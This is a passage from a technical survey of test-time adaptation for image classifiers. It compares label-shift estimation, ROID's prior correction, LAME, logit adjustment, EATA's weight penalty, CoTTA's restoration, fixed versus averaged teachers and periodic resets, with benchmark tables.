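The left side comes from the stream. p(ŷ|y) comes from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for inputs of each true class, and solving the equations means inverting this matrix. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) calls this method black-box shift estimation, because it uses only the model's predictions. The paper proves that the estimates converge to the true frequencies as data accumulate if p(x|y) is fixed, every class in the stream also occurred in training, and the matrix is invertible. Measuring the matrix requires labelled data like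 the training set, but a developer could measure it once and supply it with the model.

*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) proposes a method that uses the model's probabilities instead of its predicted classes. The method is a case of expectation-maximization, a general technique for fitting a statistical model when some variables are hidden.

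1. Start with the class frequencies of the training data.
2. Reweight every prediction with the current estimate, using the formula above.
3. Average the reweighted predictions over the stream, and take the average as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

On the street with 90% pedestrians, the estimate goes from 0.50 to 0.64, 0.73 and 0.78, and eventually reaches 0.90.

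Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on an artificial problem with two classes, using a small network trained on equal numbers of each. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, expectation-maximization estimated its share at 14.7% and the confusion matrix at 18.1%. Neither estimate was very close, but reweighting with them raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% and 93.1% respectively. The true frequencies would have given 94.0%. When the classes stayed equally common, the correction lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

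Short streams give noisy estimates. With 64 objects, the estimated share of pedestrians on the street has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and with 1,000 classes, most classes have no examples in a batch of 64. Lipton and colleagues note that a longer window reduces the noise but makes the estimate less current. For example, a traffic jam might end before there is enough data to estimate its class mix reliably.

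Both methods assume that p(x|y) stays fixed. The confusion matrix comes from data like the training set, so its error rates hold for the stream only if each class still looks the same. Expectation-maximization relies on this assumption every time it reweights a prediction. If fog has changed how objects look, both methods will still estimate the class mix, but the estimate may be far off.

### One stream, two explanations

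*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that real shifts often combine a new class mix with new inputs. Research on adaptation mostly treats the two separately, and the survey by Maharana and colleagues covers only input shift. Combined shifts are difficult because the same unlabelled stream can have more than one explanation. The table gives two explanations for a stream in which 74% of objects look narrow. Either the street has more pedestrians, or the class mix is unchanged but fog hides the outer edges of objects and makes them look narrower.

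| | Training | New class mix | New appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians among all objects | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Pedestrians that look narrow | 80% | 80% | 98% |
| Cars that look narrow | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| All objects that look narrow | 50% | 74% | 74% |
| Pedestrians among narrow objects | 80% | 97% | 66% |
| Pedestrians among wide objects | 20% | 69% | 4% |

Width is the model's only input, so no amount of unlabelled data can separate the two explanations. Both estimation methods would give an estimate of 90% pedestrians in either case. But the model should classify wide objects differently depending on which explanation is true. If the class mix has changed, it should call everything a pedestrian, which raises its accuracy from 80% to 90%. If the cause is fog, doing that would lower its accuracy from 74% to 50%.

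Richer inputs don't remove the problem in principle, because the same images can be labelled in many ways, each implying a different combination of class mix and appearance. Lipton and colleagues say that without assumptions about how p(x, y) changes, "the task is impossible". The boundary between the two kinds of shift also depends on how finely the developers divided the classes. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a "car" class that was mostly sedans in training and is mostly trucks in use. That is a change in the appearance of cars, but it would be a change in the class mix if sedans and trucks were separate classes.

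### What would decide between them

Another measurement can tell a changed class mix from changed inputs if the fog doesn't affect it. Suppose the vehicle also has a radar that measures speed, and that 90% of pedestrians and 10% of cars move slowly in any weather. Then 82% of objects will be slow if pedestrians make up 90% of them, and 50% will be slow if pedestrians make up half.

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) generalizes this idea as sparse joint shift. The class frequencies and a few features may change, but the distribution of the other features, given the class and the changed features, must stay the same. If that distribution differs enough from one combination of class and changed-feature values to another, unlabelled data are enough to determine the new joint distribution. If every feature may change, the assumption rules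 nothing out and the ambiguity returns.

The theory is sounder than the proposed estimation algorithms, in which *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) found inconsistencies that could keep them from finding the best solution. The assumption also probably doesn't suit a camera in fog, because fog alters nearly every pixel and probably most of the features an image network computes.

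An operator can sometimes rule out a pure change in class mix. In the example, such a change can only produce a share of narrow objects between 20% and 80%. If 92% looked narrow, the equation would give π = 1.2, which is impossible, so appearance must have changed. Lipton and colleagues suggest a more general check, which requires the training data. The operator reweights that data to the estimated class frequencies and compares its features with those of the stream. A difference larger than sampling error means that p(x|y) has changed. But passing the check doesn't prove that p(x|y) is unchanged, because the foggy stream with 74% narrow objects would pass.

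Labeling a few objects would be more decisive. Pedestrians make up 69% of the wide objects if the class mix has changed and 4% if the inputs have changed. An operator could label ten wide objects and accept the new class mix if at least three were pedestrians. That rule would be wrong less than 1% of the time under either explanation.

### Objectives that even out predictions

Test-time adaptation normally has neither labels nor a second sensor, so many methods settle the ambiguity by assumption. They treat uneven predictions as a sign of error and push them towards equal class frequencies. A common way to do this is to maximize mutual information, which means minimizing

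L = average of H(p(x)) − H(p̄)

where p̄ is the average prediction over the batch. Minimizing the first term makes each prediction more confident, as in Tent. The second term rewards the model for using all classes equally, so collapse no longer lowers the loss.

On a street where 90% of objects are pedestrians, however, mistakes can lower this loss. If every prediction is correct and fully confident, L is −0.33. If the model instead mislabels 40 of the 90 pedestrians in every 100 objects as cars, still with full confidence, its predictions split evenly between the two classes and L falls to −0.69.

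Evening out the predictions helps when all classes in the stream are equally common. Chung, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, found that EATA predicted some classes too often and others too rarely on such a stream from ImageNet-C. They added a loss that groups features around a prototype for each class, and another that keeps features near prototypes computed from the training data. The predictions became more even, and accuracy rose from 49.81% to 51.32%. The gain is small, and the method needs a sample of the training data before deployment.

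*Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2023) provides the best test on both kinds of stream. It starts with a loss that, like entropy, rewards confidence, and adds the components of its method, ROID, one at a time. The loss weighting gives more influence to confident predictions that differ from the model's recent average, which discourages the model from favouring one class. The table shows average error in per cent on streams that pass through several conditions, with the images in each condition either shuffled or sorted by class. The two columns average over different networks and datasets, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

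| Version | Shuffled | Sorted by class |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 61.7 | 54.6 |
| Confidence loss only | 52.6 | 80.0 |
| + loss weighting | 46.1 | 60.4 |
| + averaging with the original weights | 45.0 | 46.7 |
| + consistency between altered copies of an image | 43.9 | 45.7 |
| + prior correction | 43.9 | 26.8 |

Pressure towards even predictions therefore helped on the skewed, sorted streams as well as on balanced ones. It reduced error on the sorted streams by 20 points, probably because preventing collapse outweighed the mistakes it introduced, but the result was still worse than the frozen model. The large improvement came from keeping the pressure during learning and restoring the uneven class mix at the output.

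### ROID's prior correction

ROID's last step applies the reweighting formula. Marsden and colleagues assume that the loss weighting has left the model with equal class frequencies, so p_old(y) is the same for every class. They estimate the new frequencies as the average prediction p̂ over the current batch. Because a batch is small, they smooth this estimate:

p̄_k = (p̂_k + γ) / (1 + γC), with γ = max(1/N, 1/C) / max_k p̂_k

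C is the number of classes and N is the batch size. With ten classes and a balanced batch of 64, γ is 1, p̄ is the same for every class, and the correction has no effect. In a traffic jam, p̂ might be 0.91 for cars and 0.01 for each other class. Then γ is 0.11, and p̄ is 0.49 for cars and 0.06 for each other class. The smoothing reduces the ratio of cars to each other class from 91:1 to about 8.5:1.

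This can correct an uncertain prediction for a car at the back of the jam. But the model will also label a real pedestrian as a car unless the uncorrected probability of "pedestrian" is more than 8.5 times that of "car". If the estimated frequencies are right, the correction lowers total errors, but some errors matter much more to a driver than others. The harm doesn't last, because the correction doesn't change the weights and is computed from scratch for each batch.

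The estimate p̂ equals the result of the first round of expectation-maximization, which put the share of pedestrians at 0.64 in the earlier example when the true share was 0.90. Stopping after one round makes the correction cautious, but it can still treat changed inputs as a changed class mix. If fog leads a model to give "geyser" an average probability of 0.25 across a balanced batch of 64 ImageNet images, the correction favors "geyser" over the other classes by a further factor of about 5.

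On Marsden and colleagues' shuffled streams, the correction did not change the average error, presumably because ROID's other parts had already removed most of this bias. The 19-point gain on sorted streams is a best case. Sorting puts only one or two classes in most batches, so knowing the class mix is almost enough to identify the label. Marsden and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as the correlation weakens.

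### LAME: letting similar inputs agree

LAME, or Laplacian Adjusted Maximum-likelihood Estimation, is the method Boudiaf and colleagues proposed instead of updating weights. It also corrects only the output, but without estimating class frequencies. For each input i in a batch, let qᵢ be the frozen model's probabilities and zᵢ the corrected ones. LAME minimizes

Σᵢ KL(zᵢ ‖ qᵢ) − Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · zᵢ · zⱼ

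The KL divergence in the first sum measures how far each corrected prediction has moved from the original. In the second sum, wᵢⱼ is the affinity between two inputs, which is higher the closer their features are, and the product of zᵢ and zⱼ is largest when both put their probability on the same class. LAME therefore keeps predictions near the model's own while drawing similar inputs towards the same class. It starts from zᵢ = qᵢ and repeats the update

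zᵢₖ ∝ qᵢₖ · exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · zⱼₖ)

for every input i and class k until the values settle.

Suppose the model gives an object a 0.4 probability of being a car and a 0.6 probability of being a pedestrian. Two similar objects in the same batch each have an affinity of 1 to it and a 0.9 probability of being a car. The first update multiplies 0.4 by e^1.8 and 0.6 by e^0.2, which raises the probability of "car" to 0.77. In a traffic jam this change is usually right, because most neighbors belong to the same class. In a shuffled batch of 64 ImageNet images, hardly any two share a class, so a close neighbor is more likely to shift the prediction toward the wrong class. If all the affinities were equal, the update would favor whichever class was most common in the batch.

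Boudiaf and colleagues found this pattern in their tests. On three streams with correlated classes, two of them from real video, LAME raised accuracy by 6.7 points on average and by 15 points on the best stream. On shuffled, balanced streams it didn't help, and its accuracy was at worst about half a point below the frozen model's. It used about half the time and memory of methods that update weights, since it needs no gradients.

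Later tests gave consistent results for correlated streams but not for shuffled ones. The table gives error rates in per cent from Gong and colleagues and from Marsden and colleagues. Marsden and colleagues used ImageNet-D109, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and other images in 109 classes.

| Test | Frozen model | LAME, shuffled | LAME, correlated or sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong, CIFAR10-C | 42.3 | 44.1 | 36.2 |
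| Gong, CIFAR100-C | 66.6 | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| Gong, ImageNet-C | 86.1 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| Marsden, ImageNet-D109, Swin transformer | 51.4 | 86.3 | 30.4 |
| Marsden, ImageNet-D109, vision transformer | 53.6 | 88.0 | 35.4 |

Marsden and colleagues attribute LAME's losses on shuffled streams to its predicting too few classes in each batch. On shuffled CIFAR100-C they measured an error of 98.5% for LAME and 46.4% for the frozen model, while Gong and colleagues found that LAME lost only 2 points on the same dataset. Heavy corruption can't explain the larger loss, because in Marsden and colleagues' test LAME's error was 98.0% even on brightness, where the frozen model's was 29.5%. LAME's only setting, the affinity function, may have been too strong for the features of the network they used. An operator would have to choose it without knowing whether the stream will be shuffled.

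### Logit adjustment when classes are missing

In a traffic jam, the class mix also affects learning, and neither LAME nor ROID's prior correction changes what the model learns. *Logit-Adjusted Test-Time Adaptation under Partial Class Imbalance* (Weerasinghe, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2026) studied streams in which many of the classes never appear. The researchers first used entropy minimization to adapt a small digit classifier on noisy images of a single digit. Its accuracy on all ten digits rose and then fell. They attribute the decline to β, the shift parameter in batch normalization, which drifts toward favoring the visible class.

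Their remedy puts the estimated class frequencies π into the loss. Before computing the entropy, it replaces each logit z_k by

z_k + τ · log π_k

with τ = 1. To estimate π, it counts the predicted classes in a batch, takes the square roots of the counts and rescales them to add up to 1. A running average then moves 90% of the way to the new value.

The earlier example with a single adjustable offset shows why this helps. In that example, a run of cars moved the boundary past the pedestrians in five steps. With the adjustment, π sets the odds of a car at 19 to 1 in the first batch and 199 to 1 in the second. The adjusted predictions become almost certain, so minimizing entropy barely changes the offset. The offset stays below 0.09, so a model that predicts from its unadjusted logits still recognizes the next pedestrian.

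Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, using a stream that contained only 100 of the 1,000 classes and had 150,000 images for each corruption. They measured accuracy on separate images from all 1,000 classes, so forgetting the other 900 would lower the score. The table gives the average accuracies for ResNet-50, in per cent.

| Method | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
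| Frozen model | 18.0 | n/a |
| Tent | 23.7 | 34.4 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 29.7 |
| EATA | 25.9 | 29.4 |
| SAR | 32.6 | 34.5 |

Another table in the same paper lists these results under severity 3, but the frozen model's 18.0% matches other measurements at severity 5. The adjustment also made Tent much steadier. Without the adjustment, Tent's highest accuracy during a run was on average 64% above its mean accuracy. The adjustment reduced that gap to 5%.

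SAR gained only 2 points because it was already fairly stable, and EATA's accuracy fell on some corruptions, from 23.1% to 18.8% on motion blur and from 30.2% to 25.3% on snow. The weak point is probably the estimate of π. It comes from the model's own predictions, so it can't separate a common class from one that the corruption makes the model over-predict. With vision transformers, Weerasinghe and colleagues had to wait 100 steps before applying the adjustment, because wrong early estimates could themselves cause a collapse.

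### Testing for the confusion directly

One can test whether a method mistakes a new class mix for new inputs by changing only the class mix. *Tail Cues, Principal Corrections* (2026) does this for TALOR, a method that corrects, among other things, shifts in the average of a model's features. A change in class mix also shifts that average, so TALOR could wrongly correct features that were fine. On clean ImageNet images with a long-tailed class mix, TALOR changed a vision transformer's accuracy by less than half a point, even at an imbalance factor of 100.

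This result is good, but the test was mild. With 1,000 classes and that factor, the most common class supplies less than 0.5% of the images, so the average feature should move little. A traffic jam, where one class might supply 90% of the images, would be a much harder test.

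## Does holding the model close to its original weights prevent forgetting?

Keeping a model close to its original weights can limit the damage from bad updates. Those weights were learned from correct labels, and the operator already has a copy of them. But useful learning also moves the model away from them, so the designer has to decide which changes to resist and how strongly.

### EATA's penalty on important weights

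EATA resists changes most in the weights that matter for ordinary inputs. It adds a penalty to its entropy loss:

L = S(x) · H(x) + λ · Σ ωᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ°)²

S(x) is the factor that selects and weights inputs, H(x) is the entropy, θᵢ° is the original value of weight i, and λ is the overall strength of the penalty. The importance ωᵢ sets how strongly the penalty resists a change in weight i. Niu and colleagues estimate ωᵢ once, before adaptation begins.

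1. Collect Q unlabelled inputs that resemble the training data.
2. Run the source model on them and take its most probable class as the pseudo-label.
3. For each input, compute the gradient of the usual training loss with respect to each adjustable weight.
4. Square these gradients and average them over the Q inputs.

The gradients are squared before averaging because, in a trained model, gradients from different inputs largely cancel. Suppose one weight has a gradient of +0.3 on one image and −0.3 on another. The average is 0, although changing the weight would affect both predictions. The average square, which measures the weight's importance, is 0.09. A second weight with gradients of +0.1 and −0.1 has an importance of 0.01.

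When fog arrives, moving either weight by one unit would lower the entropy by 0.18. Each weight moves until the penalty's gradient, 2λωᵢ times the distance from its original value, equals 0.18. With λ = 10, the first weight settles 0.1 from its original value and the second 0.9. Moving both by 0.5 would lower the entropy just as much, but the sum of ωᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ°)² would be 0.025 instead of 0.009.

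The penalty comes from elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017 for networks that learn several labelled tasks in turn. After a network learns a task, its loss on that task is roughly a bowl with the trained weights at the bottom, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. The average squared gradient estimates the steepness along each weight, so the penalty approximates the old task's loss without the old data. The approximation treats each weight separately and is accurate only near the bottom of the bowl.

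EATA has no labels for this calculation, and its pseudo-labels distort the estimate. When a two-class model gives one class a probability of 0.9, the loss gradient with respect to the log-odds has size 0.1 if that class is correct and 0.9 if it isn't. Weighting the two cases by the model's probabilities gives an average squared gradient of 0.09, but using the likelier class as the pseudo-label gives 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, both methods give 0.25. Pseudo-labels therefore make the importances depend too much on inputs where the model's predictions are uncertain.

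Going without resets doesn't seem to have hurt EATA on ImageNet-C. Over the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, its average error was 52.2% when Niu and colleagues reset the model before each corruption and 52.0% when they never did. ETA, which has no penalty for moving away from the original weights, reached 51.9% with resets. The penalty raised the error by about 0.3 points in the short run, but it helped the model keep nearly all its clean accuracy over the whole sequence.

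Press and colleagues found that the penalty also accounted for the difference between EATA's 35.4% accuracy and ETA's 1.1% on CCC-Medium. But they found a larger loss of accuracy from the penalty on the shorter Concatenated ImageNet-C, where EATA was 2 points less accurate than ETA. Reducing the penalty's strength, λ, from 2,000 to 100 raised EATA's accuracy there from 41.8% to 46.7%, but more than halved it on CCC-Hard. The best strength depends on how long and how hard the stream will be, which an operator can't know beforehand.

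A stronger penalty isn't always safer, either. With a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, below the frozen model's 42.0%. Press and colleagues tried to stabilize it by raising λ from 2,000 to 3,000 and 4,000, and accuracy fell to 27.8% and 16.5%. Overshooting could explain the drop. In plain gradient descent with learning rate α, the penalty moves a weight back by a fraction 2αλωᵢ of its distance from the original value. If that fraction is above 2, the weight lands on the other side of the original value, further away than it started. Holding the weights too close to their original values can't explain the drop, because weights that didn't move at all would give the frozen model's 42.0%. Press and colleagues also estimated the importances ωᵢ from corrupted images, which probably produce larger gradients and so make overshooting more likely.

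EATA also needs at least about 300 inputs known to be ordinary to compute the importances. Niu and colleagues suggest picking them out of the stream with a detector for unusual inputs, but a car first used during a week of fog would have none to pick. It would be simpler for the developer to compute the importances before release and ship them with the model. The importances take up little space because EATA adjusts only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers.

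### CoTTA's random restoration

CoTTA, the 2022 method of Wang and colleagues, updates every weight in the network, so it has more to lose. It combines three safeguards.

- The student learns from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's.
- When the source model is unsure about an input, the teacher predicts 32 randomly altered copies of it, with changes such as blur, noise and flipping, and the student learns from the average. When the source model is confident, the teacher predicts the input as it is, because averaging sometimes made those predictions worse.
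- After each update, every weight of the student has a small probability p of returning to its original value.

Wang and colleagues set p to 0.01, so a weight keeps its changes for about 100 steps on average. They tested the method on a stream of the 15 CIFAR10-C corruptions, adding the safeguards one at a time. The table shows the percentage error on the first, 11th and 12th corruptions and on the whole stream.

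| Version | Gaussian noise (1st) | Brightness (11th) | Contrast (12th) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New batch statistics only | 28.1 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| Tent | 24.8 | 12.2 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Averaged teacher | 27.2 | 9.4 | 13.1 | 18.3 |
| + averaged predictions | 24.5 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 17.4 |
| + random restoration | 24.3 | 7.5 | 10.6 | 16.2 |

Restoration made almost no difference at the start, as we would expect if it repairs damage that builds up over time. By the 12th corruption, it improved performance by 3 points. Without it, the model did worse on contrast than one that only recomputes its statistics.

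CoTTA also remained stable on the driving benchmark, where Wang and colleagues repeated the sequence of fog, night, rain and snow ten times. Its score at night was 41.2 in the first round and 41.0 in the last, while Tent's fell from 40.2 to 29.8. But that test had only 16,000 images. On CCC, which has millions, CoTTA did worse than the frozen model at every level of difficulty.

A 2026 study, *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested whether CoTTA would have done better with a different restoration rate, the fraction of weights it randomly resets to their original values. The researchers ran CoTTA through each benchmark 20 times in a row. On ImageNet-C, its accuracy was 53.5% with no restoration, 52.8% at their default rate of 0.001 and 24.8% at 0.01. On CIFAR10-C, the same settings gave 52.7%, 56.0% and 53.7%, and only a rate of 0.1 helped much, giving 73.1%.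 No single rate did well on both benchmarks. One possible reason is that a network's weights depend on one another, and restoring a random few leaves a combination that neither training nor adaptation would have produced.

### ROID's averaging with the source weights

ROID avoids the patchwork by moving every adjustable weight a little. After each update, it sets

θ ← 0.99 · θ + 0.01 · θ₀

where θ₀ stands for the original weights. An update's effect halves every 69 steps, so the model stops depending on old updates. If the updates push a weight the same way by an amount s at every step, the weight settles at a distance of 99s and stays there.

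Randomly restoring weights at a rate of 0.01 keeps a weight, on average, as far from its original value as moving every weight 1% of the way back at each step. EATA's penalty works in almost the same way, but at a different rate for each weight. With Niu and colleagues' ImageNet settings, and ignoring momentum, each step removes a share of the distance equal to the weight's importance, ωᵢ. All three methods therefore limit how far a steady push can move the weights, however long the stream lasts, but the limit may not be tight enough to prevent harm.

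Marsden and colleagues introduced averaging with the source weights after an experiment on narrow data. They ran Tent on 40,000 ImageNet-C images with a single corruption, then tested the model on separate images with every corruption and on clean ones. A higher learning rate improved accuracy on the same corruption and similar ones, but lowered it on the others and on clean images. The same thing happened when they trained the model with correct labels, so learning from a narrow set of inputs can cause forgetting even without wrong pseudo-labels. Averaging prevented the large losses and kept much of the gain.

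This explains why averaging helped ROID on streams sorted by class, which are very narrow at any moment. It reduced the error there by 14 points. When Marsden and colleagues shuffled several conditions together, averaging raised the error slightly, from 46.4% to 46.9%, presumably because a broad stream already keeps the model from specializing.

ROID is more practical than EATA in that it needs only a copy of the original normalization weights and no ordinary inputs. But its weight averaging doesn't guarantee that it will outperform the frozen model. With a vision transformer on CCC-Hard, ROID did slightly worse than the frozen model.

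### Updating only part of the network

Tent, EATA and ROID leave more than 99% of the weights frozen. This saves memory, and an operator can recover the exact source model by restoring the few weights that changed. But freezing most of the weights doesn't keep the adapted model's behavior close to the original. In the earlier example with a single adjustable offset, every other weight was frozen, and the model still came to classify every object as a car.

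The buffer layers of Kim and colleagues, which take all the updates while the original network stays frozen, show the same limit. The table gives average percentage errors over a stream of 15 corruptions for three methods, each updating either the normalization layers or a buffer.

| Method | CIFAR10-C, normalization | CIFAR10-C, buffer | CIFAR100-C, normalization | CIFAR100-C, buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
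| Tent | 86.9 | 29.2 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| EATA | 53.9 | 28.7 | 87.4 | 53.0 |
| CMF | 28.2 | 27.7 | 96.7 | 49.6 |

Tent's error of 86.9% on CIFAR10-C is far above the 20.7% that Wang and colleagues reported, so the table shows the buffer's effect more reliably than each method's usual performance. The buffer prevented Tent's failure on CIFAR10-C, but on CIFAR100-C Tent failed almost completely even with every original weight intact. The best buffer result there was still worse than the frozen model's error of about 46%.

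The position of the adjustable part also matters. With batches of four on CIFAR100-C, Tent's error was 48.0% with the buffer early in the network, 80.2% in the middle and 98.4% near the end. Kim and colleagues suggest that these corruptions mostly change simple features, which the early layers compute, so a correction works best there. A late buffer acts closer to the final decision, where it may be easier to push every input towards one class.

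### A teacher that moves and a teacher that doesn't

The methods so far hold the weights in place. Another option is to hold the training signal in place by giving the student a teacher that never changes. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework* compares this with the usual running average, in which the teacher keeps a share a of its own weights at each step and takes the rest from the student. After n steps, the teacher's weights are

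θ_teacher,n = aⁿ · θ₀ + (1 − a) · Σ aⁿ⁻ⁱ · θ_student,i

where the sum runs over all the students so far. The original weights keep a share of aⁿ. With the usual a of 0.999, this is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. A CCC run has about 117,000.

A small share doesn't in itself make the teacher bad, since the recent student weights that replace the original ones may still be close to them. Subtracting θ₀ from both sides shows that the teacher's displacement from the original weights is a running average of the student's. The teacher trails the student by about 1,000 steps, and the rule doesn't pull either of them back toward θ₀. If the student gets worse, the teacher eventually does too, and then it supplies worse pseudo-labels. Setting a to 1 breaks this loop by keeping the teacher fixed, so changes in the student can't make its mistakes worse.

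The researchers first tested the two kinds of teacher without any other safeguards. They used CoTTA's consistency loss, which trains the student to match the teacher's predictions, and the contrastive loss from the method AdaContrast, which pulls together the features of two altered copies of the same image and pushes apart those of different images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent. The second row comes from the study's other experiments.

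| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC-Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| New batch statistics only | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Consistency, averaged teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency, fixed teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive, averaged teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive, fixed teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

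After one pass, the choice of teacher made little difference, so ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the problem. Over longer streams, the averaged teacher failed with both losses, while the fixed teacher did not fail with either.

With the consistency loss, however, the fixed teacher only prevented harm, and the model performed only as well as one that recomputes its batch statistics and learns nothing. The contrastive loss did add about 5 points on both long streams. The researchers attribute such gains to the student and teacher receiving different versions of each image, which gives the student something to learn even from a teacher with the same starting weights.

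They then replaced the averaged teacher in complete methods. The only other change was that predictions always came from the student. The table below gives accuracies in per cent with batches of 64. All columns except CCC-Medium are for 20 passes. In DomainNet-126, a model trained on photographs is tested on other kinds of picture.

| Method | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet-126 | CCC-Medium |
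|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 54.7 | 16.8 |
| New batch statistics only | 79.1 | 31.4 | 54.4 | 27.3 |
| EATA | 61.6 | 43.3 | 61.9 | 36.3 |
| CoTTA, averaged teacher | 56.0 | 52.8 | 45.6 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.3 | 35.4 | 56.0 | 26.3 |
| AdaContrast, averaged teacher | 81.8 | 18.8 | 61.7 | 2.4 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 85.4 | 40.4 | 64.4 | 23.6 |
| RoTTA, averaged teacher | 82.3 | 13.2 | 50.3 | 1.1 |
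| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 79.7 | 32.9 | 56.6 | 21.7 |

With the averaged teacher, the model scored at least a point below the frozen model in 21 of 40 cases, which covered four methods, five benchmarks and two batch sizes. With the fixed teacher, this happened in only three cases, all with batches of 10.

On CCC-Medium, all three methods in the table did worse with a fixed teacher than new batch statistics did alone. On CIFAR10-C, CoTTA's student did worse than its own fixed teacher. The teacher, which is the original weights with new batch statistics, scored 79.1%, while the student reached only 68.3%, so an operator would have done better to use the teacher. A fixed teacher stops the training signal from getting worse, but a student with a high learning rate can still learn badly.

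EATA was the best method in the table on CCC-Medium, so holding the weights worked better there than holding the teacher. But on CIFAR10-C, its accuracy fell from 79.8% on a single pass to an average of 61.6% over 20 passes. Niu and colleagues set λ, the strength of the penalty, to 1 on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet, so the penalty may have been too weak on CIFAR10-C.

### How much an anchor limits learning

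Anchoring a model to its source weights could prevent it from learning what it needs for data far from its source data. The clearest case is CoTTA on ImageNet-C. With its averaged teacher, accuracy was 36.8% on a single pass and averaged 52.8% over 20 passes, so the model kept improving long after the first pass. With a fixed teacher, accuracy was only 35.4%. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, the fixed teacher lowered accuracy by 11 points.

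CoTTA's 52.8% is less reliable than it looks, partly because the stream repeats the same images 20 times, which may favor a method that can keep fitting them. With every repetition, CoTTA also misclassified more of the images that the source model had classified correctly, even while its overall accuracy was high. With a fixed teacher, the number of these errors stayed level.

A teacher that moves more slowly is a good compromise, but only for a while. These are the accuracies, in per cent, over 20 passes for different values of a.

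| a | AdaContrast, ImageNet-C | CoTTA, ImageNet-C | CoTTA, CIFAR10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5.4 | 23.6 | 14.9 |
| 0.999 | 18.8 | 52.8 | 55.9 |
| 0.9995 | 25.6 | 55.1 | 68.6 |
| 0.9999 | 38.6 | 50.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 (fixed) | 40.4 | 35.4 | 68.4 |

On CIFAR10-C, the slow teacher (a = 0.9999) beat the fixed one by 10 points on average over 20 passes. When the researchers extended the stream to 100 passes, CoTTA with the slow teacher fell below CoTTA with the fixed one. (The paper's main text describes this stream as ImageNet-C, but the figure and the appendix give CIFAR10-C.) After 20 passes, or about 47,000 batches, the original weights' share of the slow teacher is already below 1%. The slow teacher therefore did well on average while losing nearly all of its direct link to the source model, and the damage showed only later. An operator who tuned a on the first 20 passes would have chosen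 a model that later failed.

The researchers also updated the teacher for one pass and then fixed it. This raised CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 35.4% to 45.0%, recovering more than half of the accuracy lost with the fixed teacher. On DomainNet-126 it lowered accuracy from 56.0% to 49.1%, below that of the frozen model. Fixing the teacher preserves whatever it has learned by then, including mistakes, and without labels it is hard to choose when to stop updating it.

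The results on CCC-Hard don't support the objection, though it should be strongest there because the conditions are furthest from the training data. The frozen ResNet-50 classifies fewer than 2% of those images correctly, yet ROID, which keeps pulling its weights back towards that model, scored 12.48%, the highest of the seven methods without scheduled resets in the 2026 comparison. Batch normalization probably explains much of this, because its means and variances follow the new conditions freely while the weights stay near their original values, so the model partly adapts without any learning. Fixing the teacher's statistics as well as its weights reduced CoTTA's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 35.4% to 17.6%, slightly below the frozen model's.

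A transformer has no batch statistics to update, so anchoring it to the original model leaves it less room to improve. On 20 passes through ImageNet-C, a frozen vision transformer scored 39.8%. With a fixed teacher and learning rates chosen using the true labels, CoTTA reached 40.7%, RoTTA 42.9% and AdaContrast 43.5%. With averaged teachers, the three methods did no better overall, scoring 41.7%, 40.6% and 41.5% respectively, so the anchor can't be the only limit.

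Lowering the learning rate also holds a model near its original weights. The researchers repeated a simulated drive from day into night 20 times, scoring how well the model labelled each pixel. The frozen model scored 58.4. At the default learning rate, CoTTA scored 50.9 with its averaged teacher and 60.8 with a fixed one. At a hundredth of that rate, it scored 61.5 with the averaged teacher and 61.7 with the fixed one. Such small steps would also delay any collapse, so 20 drives are too few to show whether the averaged teacher would have continued to match the fixed one.

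## When should an adapted model be reset?

ROID moves each adjustable weight 1% of the way back to its original value after every batch, while a reset moves it all the way back at once. Press and colleagues tried the simplest form of resetting, a method called RDumb, in the 2023 paper that introduced CCC. RDumb adapts with ETA's loss and restores all the original weights every 1,000 batches. With 64 images in a batch, it loses whatever it has learned after at most 64,000 images.

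RDumb scored higher than every method it was compared with. On Concatenated ImageNet-C it scored 46.5%, against 41.8% for EATA. On CCC-Medium the scores were 38.9% and 35.4%, and on CCC-Easy 49.3% and 48.2%. On CCC-Hard, RDumb led by 9.6% to 8.7%, a gap smaller than the spread between its own runs. ETA, which is RDumb without the resets, scored 1.1% on CCC-Medium, so resetting added almost 38 points there.

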